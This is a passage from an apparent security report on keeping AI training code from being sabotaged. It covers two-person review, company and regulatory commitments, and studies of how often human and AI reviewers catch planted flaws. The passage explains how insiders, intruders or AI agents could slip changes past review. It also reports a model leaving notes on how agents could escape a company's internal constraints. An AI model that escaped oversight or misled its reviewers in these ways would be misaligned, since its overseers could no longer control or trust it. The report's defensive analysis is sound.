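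The complaints about the repository mainly concern who could read the code, and they do not show that any of those people could alter a training run without approval. Limiting who can read the code helps keep it secret, but preventing sabotage depends mainly on limiting who can change it. Wide read access even has an advantage, because more colleagues might notice something odd, though it also shows a saboteur where the checks are weakest. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. RAND argues that research know-how is much harder to keep secret than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

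### Who can still get round the two-person rule

An executive can usually get a change past access controls by telling one employee to write it and another to approve it, and the log will show an ordinary reviewed change. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the company's own cars contained software that recognised official tests, as one precedent. The two-person rule helps here only if the second person can refuse without risking their job, or if alerts also go to someone the executive does not manage, such as a board member or an outside auditor. The SL5 draft leaves a gap here because it adapts American government rules for secure facilities but has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site.

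Requiring a second approval is a better safeguard against junior engineers than against executives. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, junior engineers' work attracts less attention than an executive's actions, so the second approval may be the only time anyone else looks at the change.

Two insiders who cooperate can satisfy a rule that requires a second person to approve each change. The American government's standard catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder. If the system picks the reviewer at random from 20 qualified people and one of them is an accomplice, the accomplice has a 5% chance of reviewing a given change. If only three people own that part of the code, the chance rises to 33%. Assigning reviews to code owners therefore provides more expert reviewers but makes it easier to predict who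 they will be. A company could require one approval from an owner and another from a randomly chosen engineer elsewhere, though each change would then need a second review. An intruder with two stolen accounts can also satisfy the rule without a disloyal employee, by writing a change with one account and approving it with the other.

Administrators of the review system can change the rules themselves. They might exempt an account from review, add a code owner or turn off a branch's protection for a few minutes. Google treats policies as code, so changing one requires a second person's approval. Lees and Chuvakin recommend that Google's cloud customers keep the policy, the authorities that vouch for a program and the resulting signatures in separate projects, so that different people can control them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter, and they list write-once drives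 among the storage options for training data. Some administrator will still have enough access to cause trouble, but with these controls that person would need help or would leave a record that someone else controls.

AI agents complicate the rule, which assumes that the author and the reviewer are different people. By mid-2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log attributes its actions to the engineer. If it has its own account, the engineer who gave it the task may be able to approve the result without a second person reviewing it. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it probably shares any hidden flaw or loyalty the first copy has.

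A sensible rule would give each agent its own identity and narrow, temporary permissions. It would also count the agent and the person directing it as one party, so someone else would have to approve their changes. An agent could still mislead an honest reviewer, and this risk is more than hypothetical. According to Transformer, Reuters reported that a model used inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how agents could escape the company's internal constraints.

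### What developers and regulators have promised

Anthropic's existing security commitments mostly concern theft. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which it says include more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to model weights, staff computers can run only approved programs ("binary allowlisting"), and procedures for managing changes are stricter. Anthropic says the aim is to protect weights from non-state attackers. These measures also make tampering harder, but a company could adopt all of those named here and still let one engineer, working alone, change reward code.

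An earlier recommendation from Anthropic went further, calling for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most critical systems, and anyone who needed to use them would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access. Anthropic recommended this to the industry as good practice, so it is not evidence that any company, including Anthropic, works this way throughout.

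The company's newer plans deal with tampering directly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also aims to complete, by 1 July 2027, a strong majority of a list of improvements that would protect model weights and training from attack.

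Central records would let investigators connect a change to the job that used it and the person who launched it, which is hard when each team keeps its own logs. They would also give whoever maintains them great power. The analysis also depends on AI, so a compromised model might be searching for its own misconduct. Anthropic sets these goals, judges whether it has met them and says they may change, although it promises to avoid weakening a goal merely because it has failed to meet it.

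Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

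ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists the Code's four measures against insiders. Companies must run background checks on people who might be able to read or alter unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They must also keep models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere, and check training data for tampering. The data checks address sabotage directly, but none of the four measures requires a second person to approve a change to training code.

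The Code's security requirements also exempt models less capable than one whose weights are already publicly available, according to a summary in a template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This exemption makes more sense for theft than for sabotage, because a thief may gain little from stealing such a model, but sabotaging it could still harm everyone who uses it.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. Transformer reports that neither law sets a minimum standard for the measures they describe. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

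The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most demanding of these texts, but it has no legal force. It is meant to enable AI companies to withstand a state operation equivalent to 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would require two authorised people for sensitive operations on the most important models, and two people present at all times in the most secure areas. Staff would be divided into five levels by access, with interviews of applicants and their referees for the top two. Monitoring would intensify with each level and could draw on personnel records, since disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. ByteDance says the intern it accused was unhappy about resources, which fits that pattern.

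The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against such an adversary and suggests that governments may have to help. It also classes misaligned AI models as insider threats, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions. None of these texts legally obliges companies to have a second person approve changes to training code.

### The price in speed

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Security controls do slow work down, though few companies have publicly measured by how much. Banerjee and Aarne describe many of the controls they recommend as "productivity taxes" that discourage adoption. They add that dividing knowledge among separate teams could lead to worse data filters and would concentrate power in the few people who still understood the whole system.

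Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company built prototype environments and ran workloads in them to measure how much extreme security practices would reduce productivity. The company hasn't published a figure. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some model-serving systems in isolated environments in the near future.

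BAB was easier for Google to introduce because its engineers already reviewed each other's code and most teams used the same repository and build system, so the engineers noticed few changes. Even so, Lees and Chuvakin say that when Google first used this kind of check only for monitoring, its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually blocks violations almost from the start of new projects. An AI company that postpones enforcement until its models are more valuable will probably have more old habits to change and exceptions to remove.

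The benefit is harder to measure because sabotage is rare and deterred attempts can't be counted. For a time, Anthropic sampled its post-training data and rewards to check that they matched its published principles for Claude. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That may have been right, but a clean result is reassuring only if someone has tested whether the process would detect a planted problem.

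The time spent on approvals also depends on which changes need them. A second reader who spent ten minutes on each of vLLM's 64 daily changes would need about 11 hours a day, compared with 83 for the 500 experiments in the earlier example. The case for mandatory approval is therefore strongest for changes entering official training runs or the serving stack, including changes to reward code, data filters, evaluation code, launch settings and system prompts. Experiments can run without approval if they cannot write to official checkpoints and if someone repeats the important ones before adopting their results. An hour's wait for approval matters little in a project that takes 56 days, as Olmo 3's did, but the same wait before each of a researcher's ten daily experiments would add up to ten hours a day.

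## How often do human reviewers find a planted flaw?

A second person's approval protects a training run only if that person notices the flaws in a change. Researchers have tested this by planting a flaw in code, asking people to review it and counting how many find it. The hit rate is the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent changes that reviewers flag by mistake, because a reviewer who objected to every change would catch every flaw.

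These experiments used web applications and voting software rather than AI code, and most of the planted flaws were common security mistakes. A saboteur would try harder to avoid notice, so reviewers would probably find real sabotage less often.

### The effect of telling reviewers what to look for

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 volunteers, 105 of them with at least three years of professional programming experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines. The volunteers thought the study was about code review in general. Each saw one of two versions of the code, both of which failed to check what users typed in. One version allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user types commands for the database into an ordinary field. The other accepted negative numbers where only positive ones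 made sense, which gave users a benefit they should not have had.

Of the 80 people who reviewed the version with SQL injection, 52 (65%) found the flaw. Of the 66 who reviewed the version with the negative-number flaw, 14 (21%) found it. The rate for SQL injection was about three times as high. The paper's statement that SQL injection was seven times more likely to be found is based on a ratio of odds, not of rates.

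The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 people found the SQL injection, but only seven of the remaining 52 found the negative-number flaw. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they reviewed, even after the warning.

A second experiment tested what happens when the reminder comes before the review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It copied a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long known how to defeat. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. Two of the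 groups also received a checklist.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, although the "eight times" in the paper's summary is again a ratio of odds. Reviewers who received it found the outdated method roughly three times as often. The checklists had no further effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code.

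These results are encouraging because asking reviewers to look for security problems takes almost no effort. But each participant reviewed only one change, and people might soon stop noticing the request if a company attached it to every pull request. The request also works best for flaws that reviewers already know how to recognise. Sabotaged reward code may have more in common with the negative-number flaw, which looks harmless unless someone considers how the program would handle an unusual input. About two-thirds of the reviewers of that version missed the flaw both times.

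Neither sample represents programmers in general. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end, and those who stayed may have been more diligent than average. But volunteers reviewing invented code have less reason to be careful than engineers reviewing code for their own product. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### What more preparation looks like

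Ka-Ping Yee gave his reviewers much more help in 2007, when experts examined Pvote, voting software he had designed to be easy to verify. For part of the review, he and the computer scientist David Wagner planted a flaw to test whether the experts could find an insider's attack. According to Wagner's description in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they told the reviewers that a 100-line region of a particular file contained at least one bug.

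The reviewers could read a design outline and a detailed written argument that Pvote was secure, and they could ask Yee and Wagner questions. Election officials commonly run a test in which they cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Yee and Wagner had chosen a bug that this test would miss, so someone had to find it by reading the code.

Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie in answering those questions, but promised to answer truthfully about anything the reviewers could check for themselves, such as how the programming language worked. Auditors of an AI codebase could use the same rule with a team that includes a suspect. They can save time by asking what a function returns, because they can check the answer by running it. They should give much less weight to the programmer's explanation of why the function is there.

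Wagner's post does not give the experts' score because he was inviting readers to look for the bug themselves. The post is useful here mainly because it describes how much preparation a serious search involves. PyTorch's low-level core alone contains more than 9,000 100-line regions, and nobody would tell an auditor which one to read.

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious. A company that chose its reviewers by how many flaws they reported might therefore get many more false alarms.

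The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues also found no clear benefit from years of professional experience. People who reviewed code often did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

### Why reviewers miss things

Most reviewers check whether a change does what its author says it does, and are less likely to check what else it does. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. An earlier study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, found that only about 1% of review comments were about possible security flaws. One participant in the 2021 experiment, who found the flaw only after the warning, said, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness."

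Reviewers can miss even the kinds of bugs they typically check for. The researchers had also planted one of these ordinary bugs in the 2021 code, and only 76 of the 146 participants found it. Eight of the participants who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Reviewers may think they are done after finding one problem, so an auditor who finds a flaw should still read the rest of the change.

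Large changes make flaws harder to find. MacIver (2016), a programmer summarising older research on his blog, says that reviews become less useful at about 200 lines and that reviewers become much less effective as they approach an hour of reading. This evidence is second-hand, and he is unsure how the 200 lines were counted. But reviewers in both experiments by Braz and her colleagues missed flaws in changes shorter than that, so splitting work into small pull requests would not be enough to prevent such misses.

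Reviewers may also lack the context they need, because the effect of a change may depend on code or settings outside the pull request. One participant in the 2022 experiment saw the outdated password method and assumed that another part of the software could override it. Another assumed that someone else would carry out a separate security assessment. Both assumptions would be reasonable in many companies, so a reviewer could make them and let a real flaw through. In AI training code, a reviewer cannot tell whether a new threshold in a data filter is sensible without knowing how much text it removes and from which sources. A company could require the author of the change to attach that information, and the reviewer could check it by rerunning the filter on a sample.

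Trust in the author is harder to study in an experiment, because volunteers usually know nothing about the code's author. In a company, the reviewer may have worked with the author for years. Spending less effort on a reliable colleague's changes is usually efficient, but a patient insider can earn the same trust, and an intruder who takes over the colleague's account benefits from it.

### The re-review of the University of Minnesota's Linux changes

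In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send Linux kernel developers deliberately flawed patches, or proposed changes. The project involved five patches from two accounts, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. The researchers concluded that maintainers of open-source software can miss a small harmful change presented as an improvement. The episode led kernel developers to lose trust in a group whose work they had already accepted.

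People at the university had also sent nearly 400 fixes under their own names since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. In April 2021, a new batch of patches led kernel developers to suspect that the deception had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked the community to stop accepting changes from the university and started a review of everything it had contributed, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*.

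The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes LWN's editor, took charge of the investigation. Within two days it said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, so the suspicion that set off the re-review was probably mistaken. The deceptive patches had arrived eight months earlier.

The board's report, published on 5 May, covered 435 accepted changes. The reviewers judged 349 of them correct. Another 39 were faulty and still needed correcting, and 25 had been faulty but later changes had already fixed them. Twelve no longer mattered because the code had become obsolete. Nine dated from before the research group existed, and the developers removed the remaining one at its author's request. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel.

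About 15% of the changes (64 of 435) contained a fault that the original reviewers let through, even though the project is known for demanding review and apparently nobody planted any of the faults. An AI company that rechecked a suspected saboteur's work would probably also find a good number of flaws, whether or not the suspect was guilty. To judge whether that number is unusual, the company could have the same reviewers recheck a sample of changes by people who are not under suspicion, without telling the reviewers whose work they are reading.

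The re-review took about two weeks and involved many kernel developers besides the board. Nobody appears to have published the hours they spent. At 15 minutes per change, reading all 435 once would have taken about 109 hours, not counting time spent writing corrections or discussing doubtful cases. Meanwhile, the university's honest contributors could not get their work accepted. Among other things, the board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

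The search also missed four patches that a visiting student had sent from a personal Gmail address, which was not on the board's list. The patches were for bugs that a tool had found. The University of Minnesota disclosed them voluntarily in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), which otherwise agreed with the board. A saboteur would have no reason to disclose missed patches, which is a further argument for signed changes.

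### How much a second reviewer adds

Adding a second reviewer can catch flaws that the first one misses. If each reviewer has a 0.3 probability of finding a given flaw, both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one finds it 51% of the time. This assumes independence, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't make the other's more likely.

Reviewers with the same training, assumptions and description of the change are unlikely to be fully independent. If they have identical blind spots, the second reviewer misses whatever the first one missed, and the pair still finds only 30% of flaws. Many real cases will fall between these extremes. For example, half of all flaws might be invisible to everyone on a team, while each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of spotting each of the others. One reviewer would again find 30% overall, but two would find 42%, and no number of reviewers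 from that team could find more than half.

| Reviewers | Fully independent | Half of flaws invisible to all | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |

A company that sees only the 30% average can't tell which column applies to it. It could find out by giving several reviewers the same seeded flaws (flaws planted with permission) and checking whether they all miss the same ones.

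A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of innocent changes, together they flag almost 10%. At vLLM's pace of 64 changes a day, that would mean about six false alarms a day. If one change in 10,000 were malicious, the pair would raise about 975 false alarms for each malicious change and have a 51% chance of catching it. Investigators who had seen hundreds of false alarms in a row might well dismiss a real alarm.

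It may therefore be better to change what a reviewer looks for than to add another reviewer with the same habits. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 21% of people without special instructions found the outdated password method, compared with 61% of those told to look for security problems. It would take four uninstructed reviewers, working independently, to match the hit rate of one instructed reviewer. The comparison rests on small groups and a single flaw, so the exact number means little, but adding one sentence of instructions costs far less than paying more reviewers.

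The same reasoning suggests giving two reviewers different jobs. One can check that the change does what its author claims, while the other ignores the description and works out everything the change could affect. Neither should see the other's verdict before giving their own. In the myNetwork case, the attacking agent's fake second reviewer made the student doubt his correct conclusion, and an honest colleague's early approval could have the same effect.

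### What AI-written code does to the workload

All these calculations assume that reviewers have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where that time became scarce. The company sells software to other businesses, has several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

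The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. AI did not cause the whole increase, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the gain associated with its use is about 1.5 times. But reviewers had to handle all the extra pull requests.

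Since the company also had more people writing code, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, and the records can't show how often it does. Still, reviewers who handle more pull requests without writing more comments are probably reading less closely.

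The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. If 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review at the start, and 32% of 310 had none at the end, the number without review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Anyone searching this company's history for sabotage would start with far more code that no person had reviewed than two years earlier.

In the company's own data, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are even weaker evidence about sabotage, because engineers reverse a change only after they notice a problem with it.

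The people who did review AI-written code seem to have scrutinised it. Changes labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. But they went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that a larger study by Zhong and others, covering 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. It also cites research by Duma and others, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review and that people often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code.

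This company had unusually generous AI budgets, so its pattern may not hold everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, starting in early 2024. By the end of the period, 17% showed traceable use of AI. These were less likely to have had a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

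Human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. Some of those may contain unlabelled AI-written code. Reviewers who are short of time may also be reading everyone's work less carefully. If so, an AI company could not protect its reward code just by having people write it by hand, because the same overworked people would review it. The company would have to set aside reviewing time for the most sensitive changes and track how much of it they received. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reader, and to keep track of the code that people have stopped reviewing.

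## Can AI reviewers find what people miss?

By April 2026, AI tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were at the company that He and colleagues studied. Software can read every change without getting tired, so it should catch some flaws that people miss for lack of time. It is harder to establish whether it also catches flaws that people miss even when they read carefully. Most of the evidence comes from malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the public repositories for JavaScript and Python. These packages usually steal data or run an attacker's commands, which makes them easier to recognise than a sabotaged reward function would be.

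### Rules that search the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest rules search for text, such as the name of a function that runs operating-system commands. A more careful method, taint analysis, marks data from a sensitive source such as a password file and traces it through the program to see whether it reaches an outside web address. Both methods require someone to define suspicious patterns in advance.

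In the peer-reviewed study *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages. They attribute many of the errors to the difference between what code can do and what it is meant to do. A function that runs commands may start a routine build script or give an attacker control of the machine, and the line that calls it can look the same in both cases.

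Each tool handles this ambiguity differently. Packj's static mode flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. One of GENIE's rules requires at least three kinds of system information to flow to the same web address. GuardDog combines taint analysis with a list of install scripts known to be harmless. The table also includes a tool trained on statistics about past malware and two that use language models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the study's other figures.

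| Tool | What it relies on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of a sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog | Taint analysis and patterns | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | Statistics learned from past malware | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model reading the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
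| IntelGuard | Language model comparing the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |

These hit rates probably overstate how well the detectors would catch sabotage. About 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to npm's lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious links, produced more than 90% of its detections. A saboteur at an AI company would know that colleagues review the code and wouldn't need install scripts or suspicious links. Detectors trained on old examples also get worse over time. SAP's hit rate fell from 87% on packages from 2021 to 39% on those from 2023, because attackers had switched to simpler code that looked more like ordinary code.

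Sabotage of a training stack might not use any sensitive function. Someone who lowers a data filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 has changed one number, and no general rule can determine which number is right. A company can write its own rules, for example to report every edit to reward code or every launch setting that refers to an unfamiliar dataset. Such rules help reviewers find the changes worth checking, but someone still has to judge whether each one is sound.

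### Changes that are unusual for their author

Anomaly detection can use the record of who changed what instead of the code itself. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that compares each change with the project's history. It checks whether the change is unusually large, whether it touches sensitive files such as build settings, and whether its author has worked on those files before. It also considers rejected pull requests and how established the author is. If a change fails enough of these checks, the tool flags it and lists the reasons.

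One change it caught added a malicious dependency to event-stream, a package with almost two million downloads a week. The package's owner had given extra privileges to the contributor who made the change. That contributor's changes modified 1.3 files on average, but this one modified three, including two that list the project's dependencies.

The tool found the malicious change in 8 of 15 infected projects. In a separate test on 100 projects with no known malware, it flagged less than 1% of changes in each of 56 projects. The two results shouldn't be combined, because Gonzalez and colleagues used looser settings for the infected projects. With those settings, the tool flagged about 4% of all changes in each of the two largest infected projects. Thirteen of the 15 infected projects carried the same malware, so the sample gives little evidence of how well the tool detects other attacks.

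All seven missed changes came from authors the tool classed as trusted. In one, an employee of a code-completion company had inserted advertising into someone else's project. An employee of an AI company would normally count as trusted too, so this method seems better suited to catching an intruder who has taken over an account and doesn't know its owner's habits. The edit to Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. might have stood out, but only if the account's owner rarely worked at night. AI agents make an account's history harder to interpret, because an engineer who starts using one may suddenly make larger changes in unfamiliar files for good reasons.

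### Language models that read the change

A language model can read a change along with the surrounding code, compare the change with its stated purpose and explain what looks wrong, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each kind of attack. The results depend heavily on what other information the model is given.

Guo and colleagues ran SocketAI and IntelGuard on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and their hit rates still differed by 49 percentage points. IntelGuard first retrieves similar examples from a library built from more than 8,000 reports on known threats. SocketAI has the model judge the code without such examples and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led it to withdraw a correct warning. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), which introduced SocketAI, had reported better precision than 39 static-analysis rules. Guo and colleagues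 had to rebuild the tool from that paper's description, so their version may not exactly match the original.

The closest published test to reviewing pull requests comes from *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, by Wyss, Tassio and colleagues. They took updates to existing packages, removed comments and unchanged code, standardised variable names, and asked a model whether the remaining lines were malicious. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both flagged all 209 malicious samples. GPT-4o also wrongly flagged 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates (0.4%), and Gemini wrongly flagged 75 (3.8%). RogueOne, a static-analysis tool, caught 39 of the 44 malicious updates it managed to analyse and flagged 6.7% of the ordinary ones.

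The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 209 samples, 163 copied well-known packages and ran similar cryptocurrency-mining scripts, apparently as part of one campaign. Wyss and colleagues also used 100 of the samples, including all 46 real malicious updates, to train the program that converted the model's written answer into a yes or no. That left 109 samples the program had not been trained on, all from the mining campaign.

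They also ran the system on live updates to popular packages from October 2024 to January 2025. GPT-4o read 7,661 updates and flagged seven, and the researchers confirmed none of the seven as malicious. A person could easily check seven alarms. But the experiment doesn't measure what share of malicious updates the system catches, since nobody knows whether the other updates contained anything malicious.

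*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models rarely missed a malicious file, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the files they flagged were harmless. One model's score ranged from the lowest possible to perfect, depending on the configuration. This part of the study used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, so the scores are imprecise.

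In a larger part of the study, the models had to identify what made each of 370 malicious packages malicious. They recognised 71% of the cases where code ran operating-system commands, but only 19% of those where it suppressed error messages and 12% of those where it included harmless features as a decoy. A reviewer can see in the code that it runs a command, but has to infer why the author suppressed errors, because careless programmers do that too. In a training stack, suppressed errors could let a run continue with part of its data missing.

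The human reviewers in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues also did worse on the flaw that looked harmless. None of these studies gave people and models the same code, so they can't directly show whether people or models would find more flaws.

Detecting much of the published malware may not require a sophisticated reading of the code. *MalGuard* (2025) found that a conventional machine-learning classifier nearly matched GPT-3.5-turbo's precision on PyPI packages. A model's success on such packages is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a subtle change to a data filter.

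### Datadog's screening of its own code

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses a language model to screen its employees' pull requests for malicious changes. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Its tool, BewAIre, reads each change along with information about the author and sends suspicious ones to security engineers. It splits very large changes into pieces and flags the whole change if any piece looks malicious.

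The company says that BewAIre's false-alarm rate fell from over 10% to 0.03% in six months, mostly through better prompts, better examples and a list of safe patterns to ignore. At 10,000 changes a week, that would mean about three false alarms instead of more than 1,000. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The test set contained only hundreds of changes, which is too few to establish a rate of 0.03%, since a single false alarm among 900 innocent changes would be a rate of 0.11%. The figure may partly reflect months of live use, but the company doesn't make this clear.

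Datadog does not give a hit rate for the whole test set. It claims a "balanced accuracy" (the average of the hit rate and the share of innocent changes passed) above 93.5%, so if BewAIre passes 99.97% of innocent changes, its hit rate could be as low as 87%. Datadog also reports that BewAIre caught every malicious change linked to a set of known npm attacks, but the whole test set included simulated attacks that Datadog designed to be hard to detect.

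### Backdoors in finished programs

The software company Quesma gave AI agents a harder task in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added backdoors to open-source network programs and gave the agents the compiled versions without the source code, along with tools for reconstructing approximate code. The agents usually had to name the function that contained the backdoor. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and say a skilled human could have found them relatively easily.

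Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models tested in February 2026, solving 49% of the tasks. Across all the models, 28% of the reports on clean programs described a problem that did not exist. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but concluded that this was probably normal because the program had a legitimate feature of that kind. It never checked the source of the commands, which was a message sent by an outsider.

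A later version of the ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2 Codex at an extra-high effort setting found 46% and raised no false alarms. Without that setting, it found only 9%. Zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, even if all 33 tasks had used clean programs, with one trial each.

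AI companies now have stronger models than most of those tested in these studies, so current AI reviewers may well do better. But a company would have to test them on its own code to know how much better.

### Why finding security holes is an easier skill to trust

Language models can also look for accidental security holes, and results from 2026 show how much the value of their findings depends on proof. A successful break-in, such as the one Hacktron AI says it carried out at OpenAI with an Anthropic model, leaves little doubt that the weakness is real. A report without a working attack may take a maintainer hours to disprove. Grabowski and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated ones were nonsense.

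An agent that can test its ideas can be useful even if most of them are wrong. It might suspect 200 places in a program, try an attack on each and report only the three that work. Testing removes most of the false alarms before anyone has to read them. It also helps the agent decide when to keep looking, because a failed attack may reveal how the program handles unexpected input.

No equivalent test exists for many training settings. Suppose an agent suspects that someone chose a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) to make a model slightly worse. The agent would have to retrain the model with a different value, at great expense, and a better result would show only that the first choice was poor. A mix of training data is even harder to assess, because a mix that weakens the model in one subject may improve it in another.

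An AI agent can test some suspected flaws in a training stack with little effort. It could give the reward code 1,000 answers already known to be right or wrong and count the scoring mistakes. It could also run the old and new versions of a data filter on the same sample and list the items that only one version removes, or compare a fast numerical routine with a slower version that people trust. These tests turn a suspicion into a result that a colleague can reproduce, so a company might reasonably require one before sending an AI reviewer's alarm to an investigator. Changes that no easy test can settle would be exempt, and would still need an experienced person's judgement.

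### One malicious change in 10,000

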